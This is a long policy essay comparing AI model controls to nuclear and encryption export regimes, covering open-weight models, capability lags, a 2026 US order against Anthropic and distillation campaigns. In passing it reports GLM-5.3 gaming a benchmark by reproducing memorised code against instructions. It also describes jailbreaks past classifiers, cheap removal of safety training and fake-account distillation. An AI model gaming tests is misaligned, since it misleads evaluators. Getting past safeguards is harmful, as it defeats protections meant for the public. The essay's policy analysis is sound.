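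The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials had thought 1953 the earliest probable date, but Bush and Conant's wartime estimate was almost exactly right. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had been passing bomb designs to Moscow. The US Army had also helped by mistake when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project, in August 1945. Soviet officials had 30,000 copies printed in translation. The second edition left out the first's mention of an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two.

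Uranium was harder for the Soviet Union to get than information. According to Physics Today, the country had located no promising deposits by June 1941. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set out to keep it short of uranium. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up mineral rights around the world, as well as the output of the richest mine in the Belgian Congo. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a memo to the secretary of war, estimated that the two countries controlled 97% of current uranium output. But he expected them to control only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that countries might develop in ten years or more if they ignored the cost. The rest was in Russia and Argentina.

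Stalin did ignore the cost. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Soviet geologists searched the whole country for uranium while the first ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the Soviets had enough for industrial-scale enrichment. The shortage probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than the secrecy law did, though it is unclear how much Groves's purchases contributed.

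Neither measure kept the bomb in American hands. France tested one in February 1960 and China in October 1964.

### The treaty of 1968 and the suppliers' group

By the early 1950s, too many countries knew how reactors worked for a ban on sharing civilian technology to make much sense. In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share that technology under his "Atoms for Peace" program, and a 1954 law let American companies take part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that countries were not diverting material to weapons.

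The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other countries that join promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of civilian plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate toward disarmament.

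*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, discusses why the 1968 treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. According to one of those works, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. The treaty also locked in an advantage, but the two rivals shared it. This history gives little support to the hope, which Amodei holds, of reaching an AI agreement from a position well ahead, though one case is weak evidence.

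The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries that could have built a bomb a reason to believe that their neighbors would not. Sweden, which had worked on a weapon, signed in 1968 and gave up the effort. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees also account for a good part of this, since a country under another's protection needs its own bomb less. The treaty could not bind countries that never joined, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, and it did not stop North Korea, which joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

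India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed a gap in export controls. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. The rules listed equipment that members should sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections and promised not to use it for explosives. The Soviet Union took part, as did France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

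The Nuclear Suppliers Group is not a treaty, and each member applies the rules through its own export laws and can interpret them generously. But the group closed off the simplest way around one supplier's refusal, which was to buy from another. The agreement strengthened controls that had begun long before it.

### How the encryption controls failed

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3×10^26 times as many. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995, a French student decrypted a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in about eight days,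 using idle time on university computers.

By then strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in June 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

The export rules looked absurd because they treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported but that a floppy disk with the same code could not. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of a new version as books and exported them legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code, sued the government. In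 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing rules violated free speech, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

Foreign companies were meanwhile selling the strong encryption that American companies were restricted from exporting. In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 used strong methods. American software companies were losing sales because of restrictions on methods that were already public.

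The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, began in 1996. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they exempted software in the public domain, which covered free programs such as PGP. They dropped the 64-bit limit two years later. Wider membership would have removed some foreign sellers, but copies of the software would have remained.

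In January 2000 the United States largely gave up controlling encryption exports. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers in nearly every country after a single government review, and anyone could post free source code after notifying the government. The remaining controls applied mostly to sales to embargoed countries and to specialized products for foreign governments, where officials could identify both seller and buyer.

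The policy had partly worked while it lasted. Many people use whatever their software comes with, so weak exports kept strong encryption from ordinary foreign users for several years, but criminals and foreign governments, the intended targets, could download PGP. The weak settings also stayed in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on export-grade encryption.

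### Where chips, weights and hosted models fit

Four features account for much of the difference between the two histories, and they sort the parts of AI fairly well.

| | Can people copy it? | Does it need a scarce physical input? | Can anyone observe its use? | How many suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb material | No | Yes, uranium and large plants | Partly, through inspection | Few |
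| Encryption software | Yes, for almost nothing | No | Hardly | Hundreds by 1999 |
| AI chips | No | Yes, advanced factories and memory | Partly, more easily in rented data centers | Few |
| Unpublished weights | Yes, if someone steals them | Chips to run them | Yes, by the developer | A handful of companies |
| Published weights | Yes, for almost nothing | Chips to run them, which many people can rent | Hardly, on private machines | Anyone with a copy |
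| Hosted models | No, though distillation copies part of their ability | Chips, which the provider controls | Yes, by the provider | Few at the frontier, more some months behind |

Chips are the closest match to uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking very large training runs through their chips would mostly pose problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. But chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find. They are also ordinary commercial goods that a customer can rent from abroad. And a stock of chips falls behind newer ones, while plutonium is as dangerous after ten years as when it was new. This favors whoever controls the newest factories, at least until a rival decides to build its own supply whatever the expense, as Stalin did with uranium ore.

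Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent. Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to mine uranium ore and build plants to process it. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip most of the expensive work, because the model has already been trained.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they look much more like PGP. But PGP ran on a home computer, and the largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive servers. A good encryption program also remains useful for decades, so one release was close to decisive. A model can look dated within a year, so a government that failed to stop one release can still try to stop the next, especially if, like China's, it doesn't face free-speech lawsuits. Encryption also mostly protects the person using it, so many people were safer once the controls had failed, but that is much less certain for a model that finds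 software flaws.

The closest nuclear precedent for hosted models is a proposal that was never carried out. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to lease reactor fuel while keeping ownership, so that it could set conditions on the fuel's use. Unlike a hosted model, the fuel would have been in the customer's building, where the customer could seize it. Barnard and colleagues thought a country that did so might need two or three years to turn the fuel into a few bombs.

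The Clipper chip is a less encouraging comparison. In 1993 the US government proposed this encryption chip for telephones, with federal agencies holding copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. Few people wanted such a phone when they could buy one without this access, and the project failed within a few years. Customers who dislike a hosted model's monitoring can likewise switch to an open-weight model, but they may have to accept a weaker one, whereas Clipper had no comparable advantage over its competitors.

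## What can still be controlled after weights are published

On July 27, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, developers can download the model and build on it under Moonshot's license. Moonshot can still change or switch off the version on its own servers, but not the copies others have downloaded.

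### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, slow down or close an account, repair a safeguard that fails, and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the company loses all these powers over each downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, merge it with another model, connect it to software tools and pass it on, and the developer may never know.

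Safety tests also lose much of their value. A developer tests one model before release, but other people then make variants that nobody has to test. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them variants of a fairly small number of originals. A regulator who approves the original therefore knows little about what people will end up running.

A law passed after the weights are published cannot restore the developer's control over them. A government can make it a crime to keep the weights, but it can enforce that law only against copies it finds. A copy on a private server sends nothing back to the developer, and an owner who receives a deletion order can keep a spare. A treaty would involve police in more countries, but they would have the same difficulty finding copies, and a single surviving copy is enough for the weights to be distributed again.

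License terms are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's license forbade it. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an industry analysis. Laws and licenses do restrain organizations that have something to lose, such as a bank, which will probably stop using a model that its government bans, but they won't stop a ransomware gang.

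### How much hardware a copy needs

Running a large model takes a lot of chips. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, and eight bits to a byte, the weights take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of these chips. The actual file is larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and takes 12 chips. Part of the difference probably comes from scaling factors that the four-bit format stores alongside the weights. Twelve chips is a bare minimum, because they also need room for the text the model is working on. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup of 64 or more chips for serving K3.

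K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialized parts. It has 896 experts and uses only 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves a lot of computing but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

A hobbyist with one graphics card cannot meet these requirements, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could by renting a few dozen chips. Export controls on chips can make renting harder in some countries, but most of the world's AI chips are in places where companies routinely rent them out.

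Smaller models need much less hardware. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, fits on one recent Nvidia chip. But smaller models are also weaker. Mozilla found that, on a general index of ability, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 (10 points below the top score), and the best that fits on one chip scored 40 (23 points below). The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the best closed one.

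A weaker model may still be good enough for a particular crime. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model started from publicly known flaws, including one in the Chrome browser, and built a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. A hardware limit that keeps the best general model away from most people may therefore do little to prevent access to one harmful skill.

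### Companies, platforms and buyers

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Several of the remaining chokepoints are companies.

Cloud providers are probably the most useful point of control after weights are published, because many people who use open-weight models never download them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August were open-weight. Every one of those requests ran on a host's servers, and the host can monitor users much as Anthropic monitors users of Claude. A government could require hosts to do this. Users who objected could move to a foreign host or to their own machines,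 so the rule would catch careless misuse much more often than determined misuse.

Download platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops people who wouldn't look for it elsewhere. But anyone who already has the file can post it on another site or upload a variant under another name, so a takedown is most effective in the first hours after release.

Governments can also decide what they buy. In October 2026 the United States ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, according to a headline in ChinaTechNews, which also published *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A procurement ban can keep government data out of a model that officials distrust, and the developer loses some customers, but attackers can still use the model. A wider ban would meet more resistance. In late July the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese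 models. By the end of that week, @IT reports, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

The most valuable thing left to control is the next model. When Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also waited until November 4 to publish the weights. Developers still have every option until they release a model, though whether they should stop publishing altogether is a separate decision. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models covers some closed models and reportedly no open ones so far. This is odd, because closed models are the ones a company can withdraw if the review turns out to be wrong.

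However, the next model may not come from the original developer. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, adding only more post-training, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough chips and suitable training tasks might have achieved something similar. A test on the day of release may therefore understate what a model will later be able to do.

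### How far open-weight models lag

How long a government can keep a capability scarce depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as well.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far behind open-weight models were on December 3, using an index that scores older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, it would have withheld very little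 general ability from the world, since a stronger Chinese model was already available.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier version of the comparison gave three months and about 7 points. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the newer gap. The scores of individual models are less certain. The intervals for two models from April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (155 to 166), overlap.

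Mozilla used a third method, based on data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Closed models can now complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach that length 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave models 70 tasks that each test one skill and had them attempt long attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the single-skill tasks and nearly seven on the long attacks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI is less confident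 in the long-attack estimate because it has fewer of those tests.

Two estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3, released in August, is behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The US standards agency NIST put the model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

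| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| General ability (same index) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |
| General ability (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Best available, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
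| Single cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI's cyber index) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber ability (NIST) | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

Some errors make these figures understate the true lag. The comparisons start from the day a closed model reached the public, although the developer may have had it for months. Benchmarks can also overrate a model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing code from memory after being told not to, and so reached right answers by breaking the rules of the test. The figures may also overstate the lag, because AISI did not make the special effort that a serious attacker would to get the best out of the open-weight models.

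Extrapolating open models' lag behind the frontier is risky. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't believe the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag, from a related index, was 93 days. A planner could reasonably assume a lag of three to five months for general ability and four to seven for cyberattacks, and check again after each major release.

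### Why a withheld capability comes back

If an American company builds a model with a dangerous skill and limits it to a few trusted customers, someone else will probably publish a model with much the same skill within months, partly because each level of ability takes less and less compute to reach. OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took a fifth of that and scores about 20 points higher on the index.

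Using a model of a given quality gets cheaper too. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that performance like GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, an average fall of nearly three-quarters a year. AISI found a similar difference on cyber tasks that two models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

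Methods spread as well. Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report on how it trained the model and some of the software it had used. Competitors can now study the new design and training methods, which Moonshot says make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Distillation may be another route. In September three US security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5, a claim that Mozilla's report describes as "asserted, and unshown".

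Finally, some rivals want to publish their weights because an open-weight release wins customers and attention for a company that trails the leaders. A restriction in the United States also reduces the competition such a company faces. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, Moonshot launched K3 only about a month after the US government had Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moonshot published the weights ten days after the launch.

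Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because it could build complete software attacks by itself. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. When Anthropic tested both on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, a difference small enough to be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as the one it had held back "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open-weight competitors, but NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks.

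One test does not prove that two models are equal. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. By the time the open-weight models had caught up with April's frontier models, more capable models had appeared.

### What a delay buys

A temporary restriction gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get the same capability. Suppose trusted defenders get a new capability today, open-weight models will have it in L months, and defenders need D months to prepare. Without a restriction, attackers also get the capability today, and everyone is exposed for D months. With one, the exposure lasts D − L months, or no time if L is at least as long as D. The restriction therefore shortens the exposure by L or D months, whichever is smaller.

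| Defenders need | Exposed with no restriction | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

The calculation assumes that every defender starts on the first day. A small hospital without access to Mythos Preview may have started much later, and each month of delay shortens L by a month. But defenders who repair the worst flaws first will get much of the benefit before D months are up.

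Nobody has a good figure for D, and it varies a lot. Fasano and colleagues write that the organizations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, test it and get it onto millions of machines. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, it had found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects with the help of Chinese security teams and had publicly disclosed 53 of them. Most of the rest were still secret while the projects worked on repairs, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights in about two weeks.

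A software fix can help attackers because its code shows where the flaw was, and Firefox's developers publish that code before the update reaches users. In an October report included in Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would reduce D, and a software company can do that without asking any government.

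Withholding a model may also lengthen L by denying rivals the chance to distill it.

### Safeguards that survive modification

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, publishing weights would be much less dangerous. So far they can't.

Most safeguards in published models consist of training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model still has the ability to fulfil those requests, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse the training easily. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues say that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

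Safeguards on newer models have held up no better. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but kept most of its normal abilities. In Irregular's tests, even the unaltered model refused none of the attack tasks.

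A developer can instead keep the dangerous material out of training, so that there is less skill to unlock. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the most prominent recent attempt. It scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. It failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor. The comparison did not cover what happens after an outsider tries to train the skill back in. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that a well-equipped group could restore much of it. The main benefit of filtering the training data is that this would take more money and expertise than removing a model's refusals.

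In August 2025 OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b after studying how well it would resist tampering. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats. OpenAI concluded that releasing it could add new biological risk, but other open-weight models did about as well on the test. Each developer can argue that its release adds little to what others already offer, and the overall risk then rises without any one developer having raised it much.

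David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. AISI thinks combining several precautions could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. A regulator could reasonably require developers to filter training data and try to break their own safeguards before they publish a model's weights. It should not approve a model that would be unacceptable without these precautions.

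### Adapting to spread or limiting it

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. Because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, a government that tried to stop the spread would need increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She would rather society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability (L in the calculation above).

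The events of 2026 support much of this. Mythos-level skill at building attacks spread in about five months, and defenders with early access used that time. Open-weight models also help defenders directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Similarly, Moonshot argues that owners of old software that gets little attention from security experts could now check it cheaply.

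The main argument against relying on adaptation is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told The Next Web that Delangue's argument is overstated because a hospital can't change its practices in a week the way a ransomware crew can change its tactics. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term.

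The attacks with DeepSeek's model that Ding and Anderson reported in autumn 2026 show that criminals are using these models widely, but not how much harm the attackers would have done without the model. The autumn tests of GLM-5.3 show fairly precisely what the model can do, but only in laboratories. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders who respond to an attack. Investigators could better estimate how much these models add to real attacks by recording which model an attacker used, which step it helped with and whether the attacker had managed that step before.

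For most cyber skills, limiting spread and adapting to it work together, because restricting a model allows a few months for repairs. If a government restricts a model without paying for those repairs, it only delays the damage.

Biological weapons are a harder case. The practical obstacles to making one are much greater than those to a software attack, which gives some protection for now. But if a model ever removed most of those obstacles, new vaccines and better detection of outbreaks might take years. With a D of 36 months and a lag of four, withholding the model would still leave 32 months of exposure. Delay would therefore help little, and it would be safer if no developer anywhere published such a model. A government can forbid only its own companies to publish one, so it needs rival governments to do the same.

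## Holding models back and limiting who may use them

A developer that has not published a model's weights can decide who uses the model and what it will do for them. In 2026, without waiting for a treaty, Anthropic, several Chinese developers and the American government used that power, and the Chinese government drafted rules for it. The limits took effect quickly, but some had gaps, and the American order lasted only 18 days.

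### Choosing the customers

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use the model to defend software. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 blocked less, and only Glasswing partners got it.

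Companies do much of the blocking with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model from answering when a request looks harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets slightly past them still finds nothing dangerous. Classifiers also let a company sell a model's general ability to everyone while reserving one skill for customers it has checked. But users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the classifiers, and Anthropic thinks preventing all of them is probably impossible.

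### The order of June 12

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government heard about the jailbreak, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to cut off access for every foreign national, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

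The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that the letter cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
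- An export regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation fits the order badly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. More basically, using a hosted model may not be an export at all, since the user receives answers and the weights stay where they were. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none.

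Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the government's best reply is that access gives away the technology if a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by asking it questions, a process called distillation. The essay finds this weak because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, and the export rules still let companies share such software with foreigners inside the United States. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter named only the models, not their answers.

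An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the next one of its kind will probably face the same objections. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

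### Why everyone lost access

The order exempted American citizens and lawful residents, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So the company shut off both models for everyone, including customers who used them through Amazon's cloud.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Another letter, on June 30, ended the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

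The government got some concessions. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

It is doubtful that the order kept a dangerous skill from anyone. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had good reason to want that result, but a government laboratory could easily check it, and officials could have this done before they withdraw a model. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale that would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much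 effort they need and how easily others could find them. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would score near the bottom for the gain over existing tools.

### Control by nationality

Nationality is a poor way to sort the users of a hosted model. A nationality rule would admit an American criminal and exclude a Canadian engineer who protects an American power grid. Nationality is also hard to check. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If a company demanded passports from that many users, some would borrow or buy someone else's identity.

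Under the June 26 exemption, officials stopped using nationality and took the more practical approach of approving organizations, with each approval covering the organization's staff wherever they were born. This can work for a few hundred hospitals, banks and utilities, but not for the general public. A government that wants to keep a capability from foreigners therefore has to keep it from most of its own citizens too, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos from most people.

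### How hosted access leaks

To distill a stronger model into a weaker one, a developer needs a large number of the stronger model's answers but not its code or weights. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, or write out the reasoning behind an answer so that the weaker model learns the steps.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

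Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
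| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The total comes to about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. A busy programmer might easily send that many, so a cap on each account's use would have caught little of this traffic. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The developers got around this through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If developers can get around a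 ban on a whole country on this scale, people would get around a ban on foreign nationals too.

Anthropic now looks for many accounts sending near-identical prompts, shares what it finds with other labs and cloud companies, and is trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. These measures should make fake accounts harder to use, but they will not stop a lab that buys records of real customers' conversations, which foreign developers have also done, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

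Restricting a model to customers the developer has checked seems to work better. Anthropic later reported more distillation by seven China-based labs, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that those attacks targeted its generally available models. A developer can monitor a few hundred known partners much more easily than millions of strangers. Restricted access protected Mythos Preview from copying, as far as anyone has reported, but did not stop Z.ai from reaching similar results on one test of browser attacks within five months.

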